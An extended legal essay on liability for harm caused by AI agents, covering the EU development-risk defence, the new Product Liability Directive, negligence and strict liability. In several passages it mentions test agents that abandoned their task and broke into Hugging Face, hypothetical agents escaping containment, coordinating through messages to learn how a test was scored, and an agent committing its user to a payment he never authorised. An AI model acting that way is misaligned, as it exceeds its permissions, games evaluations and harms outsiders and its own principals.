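Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defence to the thalidomide disaster. By his account, a German company sold the drug from 1957 without animal or clinical trials, doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and 4,000 babies were born with malformations. In 1976 Germany made drug companies liable even for risks that nobody could have known about, and the European Commission proposed the same rule for products in general. The European Parliament wanted to exempt undetectable defects, and member states disagreed. The 1985 Directive was a compromise that gave producers the defence but let each state remove it.

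Thalidomide is a poor example of an undiscoverable defect, because a company that ran no trials can hardly show that trials would have found nothing. But it explains why the states that used their option to remove the defence mostly did so for food and medical products. Spain removed it for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood products and pharmaceuticals. Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products.

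The EU's highest court explained the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's statute let a producer escape liability if a producer of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint because nothing showed that British judges would apply the statute that way, but it made clear that the test is objective. The producer must show that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge would not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the producer itself knew or what was normal in its industry.

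The court added one limit in the producer's favour, that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in a local Chinese-language journal. A European company might reasonably have missed it. Izquierdo Grau notes that machine translation now makes it harder for a company to plead such ignorance.

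Tesauro also thought that a single scientist's warning could defeat the defence, even if everyone else disagreed, because the danger was then no longer unforeseeable. The court did not repeat this, although its reference to the most advanced knowledge supports the same view. Tesauro's rule would be demanding for AI developers, since researchers have for many years been publishing predictions of how AI agents might go wrong.

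The outcome is less obvious when everybody knows about a danger but nobody can find it in a particular item. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the infection, but at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. The authority argued that nobody could have discovered the defect in the bags these patients received.

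The High Court in London rejected that argument. Mr Justice Burton held that once the risk was known, a producer that kept supplying the product was liable for the harm it caused, even if the producer could not find the defective items. He accepted that the defence might apply once to a product with occasional defective items, before anyone knew of the problem. The defence therefore resembles the old "one free bite" rule for dogs, except that a producer loses its protection when accessible research reveals the danger, even if the producer has not read that research.

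A Dutch court had reached the opposite result in 1999, when it excused a blood service that had supplied blood from a donor whose HIV infection was too recent for the test to detect. Burton's answer fits the reasons for the defence better. A blood service that knows roughly how many bags are infected can budget for the injuries or insure against them, even if it cannot prevent them. The difficulty with insurance arises only when nobody knows the risk exists.

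### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It settles an old dispute by counting software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Manufacturers under the Directive include AI developers and companies that put their own brand on somebody else's agent.

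The Directive covers software that a provider supplies over the internet but not services as such, so the two still have to be distinguished. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is mainly using the software. Under this test, software is a product if the provider hands it to customers as a tool, but customers are receiving a service if the provider uses the software to do something for them. The institute thinks a companion chatbot is clearly a product. An agent that works for hours with little direction from its customer is harder to classify, because one could say that the provider is using it on the customer's behalf.

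The development-risk defence remains in Article 11, and the producer still has to prove it, but courts now judge the state of knowledge over a longer period. Under the 1985 Directive, only the state of knowledge on the day the product went into circulation mattered. The new rule also covers the time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can normally supply updates until it retires the model.

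Suppose a developer releases an agent in January, researchers publish a way to detect its defect in June, and the defect injures someone in September. The old rule let the developer rely on what was known in January. Under the new rule the defence should fail, because the defect became discoverable while the developer could still have fixed it. A producer might argue otherwise, because Article 11 joins the time of release and the period of control with "or", which could be read as letting the producer choose between them. But that reading would make the extension to the period of control pointless, and the recital that explains the defence (recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles) mentions only that period.

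Article 11 also lets manufacturers escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect is in software they still control. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that a later update made a safe model dangerous, though it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The new rules also make claims easier to prove, though one of them depends on precedent. A court presumes that a defect caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect, and the European Parliament and Council explain that courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. The first victim of a new kind of failure has no similar cases to cite, but she may still benefit from a different presumption for technically complex claims. If proof would be excessively difficult, she need only show that the product was probably defective or that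 the defect was a likely cause, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

### What the member states have chosen

Article 18 again allows member states to remove the defence. A state that already had such a rule may keep it if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new rule must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and go no further than necessary. The state must also wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A government could use this procedure to remove the defence for AI agents alone. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the draft, thought the option essential for AI but expected unequal treatment, with developers able to use the defence in some countries but not others.

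The Directive does not apply directly, so each member state has to write the rules into its own law, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Hungary did so first, in December 2025. Another law firm, Reed Smith, reports in *EU Product Liability Directive* that Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026 and that twelve more states had draft laws. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

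Other countries will probably miss the deadline. In September the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Januschewsky (2026), who was about to release an app of his own, pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the rules were due to take effect.

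Hungary kept the defence but restricted it for medicines, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* adds that the restriction concerns medicines that patients use as instructed. Spain, France and Germany made similar choices under the 1985 Directive. AI developers can still use the defence in Hungary.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over carelessness instead of a defective product. It would have helped them obtain evidence from AI companies and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* notes that claims based on fault now depend on national law.

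The incidents of 2026 have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left. By then, AI agents had already caused harm during testing. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing AI liability rules back. Responding to the argument about innovation, a Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

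Britain has left the EU and still has its product liability statute from the 1980s. The statute generally applies to AI only inside a physical product, according to an expert group whose views are reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed extending the statute to software and AI systems. Its paper, *Product liability*, proposes keeping the existing defences but adapting them to digital products, and is open for comments until 14 January 2027.

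### How American courts came back to what was knowable

The Supreme Court of New Jersey once rejected the defence outright. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. The companies replied that nobody had known at the time that their products endangered these workers. The court held that this was no defence even if true, and did not decide whether the danger had been unknowable. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost over everyone who bought the product, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also wanted to spare juries long and confusing trials about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

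Nobody can warn of a danger that nobody knows about. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court considered an antibiotic that had permanently discoloured a girl's teeth. It limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a company must warn only of dangers it knew or could have known about. But it made the company prove that the information had not been reasonably available, since the company is in the best position to know.

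In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case, California's Supreme Court also made liability depend on whether the risk was knowable. Claimants there must show that the company failed to warn of "a particular risk" that was known or knowable from the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge". This test is easier on producers than the European one, because a warning from one scientist whom everyone else ignored might defeat the defence in Europe but would not be generally recognised knowledge in California.

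In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its Third Restatement of product liability law, under which a manufacturer is liable for an unsafe design or a missing warning only if the risk was foreseeable. Liability remains strict for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design. According to the European Law Institute, most US states still follow the stricter wording of the Second Restatement. The difference is smaller for warnings, because the commentary to the Second Restatement already limits the duty to warn to dangers that the seller knew or should have known about.

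These distinctions matter for AI because the copies of a model are normally identical. A copy that harms someone usually hasn't departed from its design, as a cracked bottle has. American claimants would therefore mostly have to claim bad design or missing warnings, where it matters most whether the danger could have been known.

### An AI agent that fails in a new way

Suppose a company sells a household assistant, an AI agent that can reorder medicines and remind people to take them. It passes every test the company runs. It then contacts a pharmacy's new ordering agent, misreads a stock code in the reply as a dose, and tells an elderly man to take five tablets instead of one. He ends up in hospital. Nobody has recorded an injury caused this way before. The assistant is defective, because people are entitled to expect that it won't tell them to take an overdose, but the company claims that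 nobody could have discovered the defect.

On a broad reading of the law, the company loses because everyone in the industry knows that AI agents sometimes do dangerous things that nobody predicted. It sold one anyway, just as the blood authority supplied blood that it knew might be infected. Izquierdo Grau takes this view, arguing that unpredictability is an implicit risk of any product that uses AI, so a producer cannot call it unknown. The European Parliament and Council seem to support him in a recital, where they write that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

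On a narrow reading, the company wins unless someone could have discovered this particular defect. The company knew only that something might go wrong, whereas the blood authority knew exactly what the danger was and lacked only a way to find the infected bags. Everyone knows that new medicines can have unexpected side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, the defence could never have protected a drug company, although drugs were the reason for having it. The legislators had AI in mind in 2024 and still did not exclude it from the defence. The recital about unexpected behaviour explains when a product is defective, but the defence matters only after a court has found a defect.

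The narrow reading seems closer to the law as written, and it fits the argument about insurance, since nobody can estimate the cost of a failure they have not imagined. But it would help developers less than they might hope, because a court still has to decide what the defect was. The court could describe it as a confusion between one pharmacy's stock codes and doses, which was new. Or it could say the defect was that the assistant acted on another system's message without checking it against the prescription. Researchers have known for years that AI models can misread numbers and mistake text they come across for instructions, so this would be an example of a known problem, and the stock code only its latest trigger. A court that describes the defect this way can reject the defence without accepting that general unpredictability always defeats it.

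The developer also has to prove that the defect could not be discovered, which is difficult with software. A developer can run an agent a million times in simulated conditions for less than any drug trial costs. If a failure occurs once in a hundred thousand runs, enough testing would probably have found it, and the Directive makes no exception for expensive tests. The defence is more plausible for failures that arise only when many agents from different companies interact, because no single developer can reproduce those conditions before release.

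The company's own records might decide the case. Under the Directive, a claimant with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. An internal report that described the same failure would almost certainly defeat the defence. OpenAI's observations in May would almost certainly do the same if a court applied these rules to the July attack. A report that stayed inside a rival company would not, because the knowledge has to be accessible. A drawback of this requirement is that developers that keep their failures secret make it easier for other developers to say that nobody could have known.

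A general warning would not protect the company either. The European Parliament and Council state that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. On the broad reading, a notice that the assistant "may behave unpredictably" could even count against the company, because it shows the company knew about the risk.

If the man sued in California over a missing warning, he would have to show that this particular risk was knowable from generally recognised knowledge. That wording favours the narrow reading, but his lawyers could still argue about how to describe the risk, and would presumably call it the risk that an agent acts on unchecked information. The court would first have to accept that the assistant is a product. According to the European Law Institute, American courts no longer rule that out for software, although both Restatements refer to tangible products.

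The man at least suffered an injury that the European rules cover. Those rules compensate individuals for death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warned French businesses that a company selling an agent under its own brand would be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent lost. The rules also exclude property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

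Hugging Face could not have used the new Directive even if the attack had happened a year later, because it is a company and the Directive compensates only human beings. OpenAI could also have argued that it never put its research model on the market or into service in the EU. A business in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on a contract with the developer, if it had one, or prove that the developer was negligent.

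## The case that ordinary negligence law already reaches new harms

Several legal scholars think that a claimant could often prove a developer negligent under existing law, or something close to it, even if nothing like her injury had happened before. They argue that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The maker of the household assistant, for example, could have predicted that it would sometimes tell people to take the wrong dose, even if nobody could have predicted the mix-up over a stock code.

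Describing the harm in general terms helps the claimant more with duty or scope of liability than with breach, so the strength of this argument depends on which of these is in dispute.

### Duty of care

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks. The fireworks exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's act would endanger someone standing where she was. The dissenting judge thought people owe a duty to everyone, and that a jury should decide whether the injury was too remote.

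American courts still disagree about how foreseeability bears on duty. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) draws on law professor Jonathan Cardi's survey of every US jurisdiction. Most state courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and many ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular claimant's injury. A handful ask only whether the conduct created some general range of risk. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty and leave it to later stages of the negligence analysis.

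### Scope of liability

The modern English rule on scope comes from *The Wagon Mound* (1961). The ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. Molten metal ignited cotton waste floating on the water, which set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil also fouled the wharf, which the company could have foreseen. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make the company liable for the fire, because fire was a different kind of damage.

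Defendants can be liable, however, even if they could not have foreseen how the harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a tea break. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, was severely burned. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that nobody could have predicted an explosion but found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself.

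By contrast, the claimant lost in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked an asbestos cement lid into a vat of molten salts at about 800 degrees Celsius. The lid splashed no one, but a minute or two later the heat caused a chemical change in it that produced steam, and the vat erupted over Doughty. Nobody had known that the lid could do this. Doughty argued that burns from a splash were foreseeable and that the eruption was only another way of suffering them, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

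These two results are hard to reconcile, since both victims were burned by something everyone knew could burn people. The best explanation is probably that in *Hughes* the known danger, a burning lamp, caused the injury in an odd way, while in *Doughty* the known danger of a splash had passed without hurting anyone, and an unknown danger then caused the injury.

Most of the failures people expect from AI agents look more like *Hughes* than *Doughty*. If a developer knows that its agents may damage outside systems, it should not matter that an agent did so by a method nobody had seen before. A case closer to *Doughty* might involve two companies' agents that are harmless separately but interact in a way no researcher had imagined. Still, *Doughty* shows that a court can choose the narrower description even when the broader one seems natural.

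### Why breach is harder to prove

On the same day in October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both were left paralysed. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The medical profession did not know this could happen until a textbook warned of it in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the staff had not been careless. Lord Justice Denning wrote that the court must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that kept storing ampoules this way after the warning could expect to be found negligent.

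A broader description of the harm would not have saved the two patients' claims. Doctors knew that a contaminated anaesthetic could injure people, which is why the hospital used disinfectant. The hospital could have cheaply dyed the phenol so that any leak would show, but nobody had a reason to do so. To prove breach, a claimant has to identify something the defendant should have done differently and show that what people knew at the time was reason enough to do it. "AI agents sometimes do harmful things" describes a foreseeable kind of harm, but a developer could not work out from it what to change.

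American judges often weigh precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board and sank. Under the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a second barrier between its test agents and the internet, and that an escape would cost outsiders $50 million. Assume for simplicity that the barrier would always work. The developer is careless not to build it if the probability of an escape is above 4%, because the expected loss is then more than $2 million. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is $5 million. If the probability is only 1%, the expected loss is $0.5 million and the developer may do without the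 barrier.

The two sides may get different probabilities because they describe the risk differently. The developer's lawyers might estimate a 1% chance that agents would cooperate to break into a company and find out how a test was scored. The claimant's lawyers might estimate a 10% chance that agents under test would damage an outside system. Both estimates could be right, because the second risk includes the first.

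In this example the claimant's description is better, because the barrier would stop every kind of escape and the developer should count all the benefits of spending the $2 million. American law on breach supports this approach. Abungu cites Cardi's example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers.

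The broad description is less useful if the precaution is narrow. If the agents could have got past any barrier, and only software that looked for agents leaving one another messages would have stopped them, the developer would compare the cost of that software with only the harms it could prevent. A precaution that works half the time is worth half as much. At 10%, a barrier that works half the time would save an expected $2.5 million, which still justifies its cost, but at 7% it would save $1.75 million, which is less than it costs.

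Ignoring even a very small risk is negligent when the precaution costs almost nothing. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own claim and won in 1966. This time, the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known the oil might catch fire in rare conditions. Preventing the spill would have cost the company nothing, since it was losing its own oil, so it had no good reason to ignore the risk.

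The same fire was therefore unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other. The wharf's owner could not easily argue that a fire was foreseeable, because its own workers were welding above the oil. That argument would have shown that the owner was careless too, which would have defeated its claim under the law of the time. The two cases suggest that a developer that wins the first case about a new kind of harm may still lose a later one. Foreseeability depends on the evidence, and a later claimant may bring better evidence about what people knew at the time.

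### Whether developers can blame unpredictability

Some scholars doubt that AI agents fit this scheme. They question whether a court could expect a reasonable person to predict what a model will do when the engineers who built it cannot. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a California statute, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

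Abungu would restrict that argument too, because he thinks developers choose to build unpredictable systems. Engineers define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water, beans and coffee, and does not consider where the beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices". AI developers could use simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees. They use large neural networks because these are more accurate, and they let agents plan their own steps because that makes the agents more useful. He concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they engineered.

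Abungu argues that the large sums AI companies spend trying to understand their models do not excuse them, because they are trying to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. He also gives little weight to the fact that the whole industry builds models in the same way, since courts have often found an industry's custom careless.

He proposes changes only to duty. Some states, such as Oregon, in effect presume that harm was foreseeable at this stage, and he would leave their rules alone. Others, such as Iowa and Nebraska, presume a duty but let judges deny it for reasons of policy. He would allow this only in extraordinary cases, for example where national security is at stake. His main target is states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts. There, he wants courts to recognise a whole category of foreseeable harm, covering any personal injury that results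 from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developer did not intend.)

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery and he dies. In New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular error, and a judge might dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's proposal, the family could reach a jury by showing only that a malfunctioning agent caused a personal injury. They would then have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was within the scope of its liability.

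This would remove a real obstacle in some states, but claimants would still have to prove breach, which is usually harder. Abungu's argument about choice also seems to support strict liability rather than negligence. No decision tree can do what an AI agent does, so in most cases the real alternative is not to build the agent. He accepts that the risks are inseparable from the benefits, and negligence law does not normally treat a useful activity as careless just because some risk remains. If developers should pay because they chose to create that risk, it is hard to see why a claimant should have to prove carelessness.

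### What counts as careful enough

A jury also needs a standard for judging the developer. It can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their methods change every few months. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that nobody has a single measure of when a system is good enough. For example, a model that looks for tumours can miss one or raise a false alarm. Missing one is usually worse, but a model that raises too many false alarms is useless. If one model misses fewer tumours and another raises fewer false alarms, a court would have to decide which matters more.

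Herbosch does not think a developer is careless merely because its system performs worse than a competitor's system or a human expert. A cheaper system may be worth having if its users know its limits. More training could improve almost any system, but at some point the cost exceeds the benefit. He would also ask whether the developer warned deployers about likely errors, made the system possible to supervise and kept records of its performance. A jury could assess records more easily than accuracy, and a developer that kept none would struggle to show that it had been careful.

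Herbosch thinks the foreseeability problem is exaggerated, because everybody knows that AI agents make mistakes, and the kinds of harm that follow, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash, are easy to identify. But he was writing about what he calls "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks, and he accepts that more autonomous systems may one day cause kinds of harm that nobody could predict. His assumption is already dated, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face abandoned their specific task for something else. A court could still use a category of harm broad enough to include anything an agent might do, but that would barely help it decide which precautions were reasonable.

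The claimant must also show that more careful work would have prevented her injury. This is hard to show when the agent is opaque, because even a well-built agent makes mistakes and might have injured her anyway. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing loss of chance from medical cases. Suppose proper testing would have had a 30% chance of preventing a $1 million loss. The ordinary rule gives the claimant nothing, because she has to show that testing would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Under loss of chance, she receives 30% of it, or $300,000.

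Herbosch's other refinements go further. A court could make the company disprove causation, or treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American producers are strictly liable. In his ideal system, developers would be strictly liable for all the harm their agents cause, unless an informed deployer chose to take the risk or the benefits went largely to the wider public. In the latter case, he would consider compulsory insurance so that society shares the cost. He presents all this as an adjustment of existing law, but a claimant relying on negligence law as it stands would get much less.

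Several parties may also have been careless at once. Yao describes the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Anyone could foresee that an agent with permission to negotiate might promise too much. A court would still have to decide whether the developer should have made the agent ask for confirmation or whether Heyneman should have set a limit. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where the agent exceeded what its user had authorised.

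### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers the fullest defence of negligence, although he thinks courts need to develop it. He argues that rules designed for particular activities fit badly with general-purpose models, which can cause harm in many ways. For example, someone might steal a model, or it might escape from a test before anyone has sold it. Product liability would be hard to apply in either case, whereas the duty to take reasonable care applies to everything a developer does. Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to the public, which might be lost if developers had to pay for every harm.

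He recognises that proving breach may be slow and expensive. Injured people may not find an expert to explain the developer's mistakes, because many outside specialists used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them. The organisations that test models also depend on those companies for access.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a model has behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find for the claimant with no other evidence of carelessness. He gives the example of a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. A bolder version would require the developer to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

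Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. When a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, they infer carelessness because such accidents usually result from it. This inference is harder to make for a first-of-kind harm, since nobody knows what usually causes it. Ramakrishnan's version largely avoids the problem because he defines a malfunction without reference to earlier accidents. A court could ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's own intentions. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers would meet the first test even if no agent had done so before.

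The malfunction doctrine would still not guarantee that the claimant wins. In *Roe*, Denning accepted that the patients' paralysis called for an explanation, but the hospital's explanation showed that nobody could have known of the danger. A developer could defend itself in the same way. The doctrine would, however, change who has to investigate, which matters a great deal when only the developer has the records and the expertise.

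Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is enough, even with these changes. Any liability for past harm gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, and he wants regulators or independent experts to check their work in advance.

### Losses that negligence law leaves out

A claimant who can prove carelessness may still fail because of the kind of loss she suffered. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen dug through a power cable and cut off the electricity to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover the profit on four more batches it could have processed during the outage. That lost profit was just as foreseeable, but it was pure economic loss because it did not result from damage to the owner's property.

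The rule exists mainly because financial losses spread widely. One cut cable can interrupt hundreds of businesses, and their customers and suppliers lose money too. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the accountants might otherwise owe unlimited amounts to anyone who read their report. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as that between an adviser and a client who relies on the advice, but these seldom help strangers.

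Negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from financial loss, which is a serious problem for the view that it already covers harm from AI agents. Agents mostly work with accounts, orders, messages and databases, so much of the damage they do is financial. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The developer did not commit fraud, which requires intent, and generally has no duty in negligence to prevent the customer's loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes remarks about the market. Someone who buys shares because of what the parrot said cannot sue the trader. Most people would consider the two cases very different, but existing doctrine does not distinguish between them.

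Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is close to what happened at Hugging Face. A model repeatedly gets into a company's online database and destroys nothing, but the company has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. He thinks tort law currently offers no remedy for this, although a person who did it might violate the federal computer fraud statute. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, so much of its loss may be of this kind. If so, it could prove that the break-in was foreseeable and still fail to recover most of its costs in a negligence suit.

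Ramakrishnan would keep the rule, but he wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. This duty would cover financial losses and emotional injuries, such as those a child suffers when a chatbot has sexual conversations with them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress because it might make developers liable for retiring a model that users had become attached to.

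He gives several arguments for this duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. A developer is also more closely connected to the fraud than someone who merely taught a fraudster to program, because the developer made the agent that committed it. New York's highest court used similar reasoning in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). It allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he might do so. The dissent objected that the loss was purely economic.

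Developers would have had warning of such a duty. Ramakrishnan notes that statutes in California and New York already require large developers to have safety plans that address certain crimes by their models. The main limitation is that many costly mistakes by agents, such as making a foolish trade or ordering the wrong parts, would not be fraud or any other crime if a human made them. He suggests that the duty might extend to an agent that makes an offer its business never authorised, but he is less sure of this. Companies that deal with each other can settle such losses by contract, but outsiders have no contract that covers them.

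### The British statement and the American project

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, took a similar view of existing law on 7 July 2026, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The taskforce has the support of the Ministry of Justice, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), and its chair was Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge for civil appeals in England and Wales. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that English law can deal with most disputes over such harm without special legislation.

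Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the conclusion that professionals may be negligent if they use AI carelessly or fail to use it when a competent colleague would have. It also reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

How far the conclusion about developers protects them depends on what "unforeseeable" means. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this was meant to include an unpredictable relationship between a system's inputs and outputs. If all AI is unpredictable in this sense, foreseeability must depend on the kind of harm rather than on whether anyone predicted the output that caused it, because otherwise developers would almost never be liable.

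The taskforce's position changed little between the draft and the final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Pinsent Masons noted that the draft does not bind courts and takes no position on whether the law should change. Judges may still follow it. In December 2019, a High Court judge adopted the reasoning in the taskforce's statement on cryptoassets, published the month before.

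The American Law Institute began its own project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by the law professor Mark Geistfeld. The project is one of the institute's Principles, which it writes mainly for legislatures and government agencies, but also for courts when a subject is too new to have much law to restate. American judges would be free to ignore them, as English judges are free to ignore the taskforce. For now, as Ramakrishnan observes, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

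## The case for strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing if its agent harms someone anyway. Supporters of strict liability argue that someone has to bear the loss even when care could not have prevented it, and that it should be the company that created the risk and hoped to profit from it rather than a stranger who had no say.

The developer in the earlier example reasonably did without a $2 million barrier because the expected loss from an escape was only $0.5 million. If its test agents escape anyway, outsiders bear the whole $50 million loss under negligence law. Under strict liability, the developer would probably still skip the barrier, but it would have to compensate the outsiders if the agents escaped.

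The argument for strict liability is strongest for the first victim of a new kind of harm. She will find it hardest to prove what the developer should have known, because evidence about such failures does not exist yet or is in the developer's files. Everyone else learns of the danger from her injury, so it seems unfair for her to be the one who goes uncompensated.

English judges made much the same argument about steam power. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack, although the engine's owner had not been careless. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the court reasoned that an owner whose machine is profitable can afford to pay for the damage. If the machine does not earn enough to pay, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

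Another argument for strict liability does not depend on profit. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines cannot give. Someone who hands a task that needs this attention to a machine therefore fails the people affected, even if the decision was reasonable, and should compensate anyone the machine harms. The article applies this argument to self-driving cars, robot journalists and facial recognition.

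The fair-warning objection is weaker here than it was for officials. A developer can owe damages under strict liability without having done anything wrong, so it doesn't need a rule that specifies what to avoid. It does need to know in advance that it will have to pay, so that it can set its prices accordingly, but it can learn that from one general rule that doesn't list every possible harm.

### Advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

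American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, called ultrahazardous in older cases, which stay highly risky even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. Weil is the best-known advocate of extending the doctrine to the most capable AI systems. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would combine it with compulsory insurance and with punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

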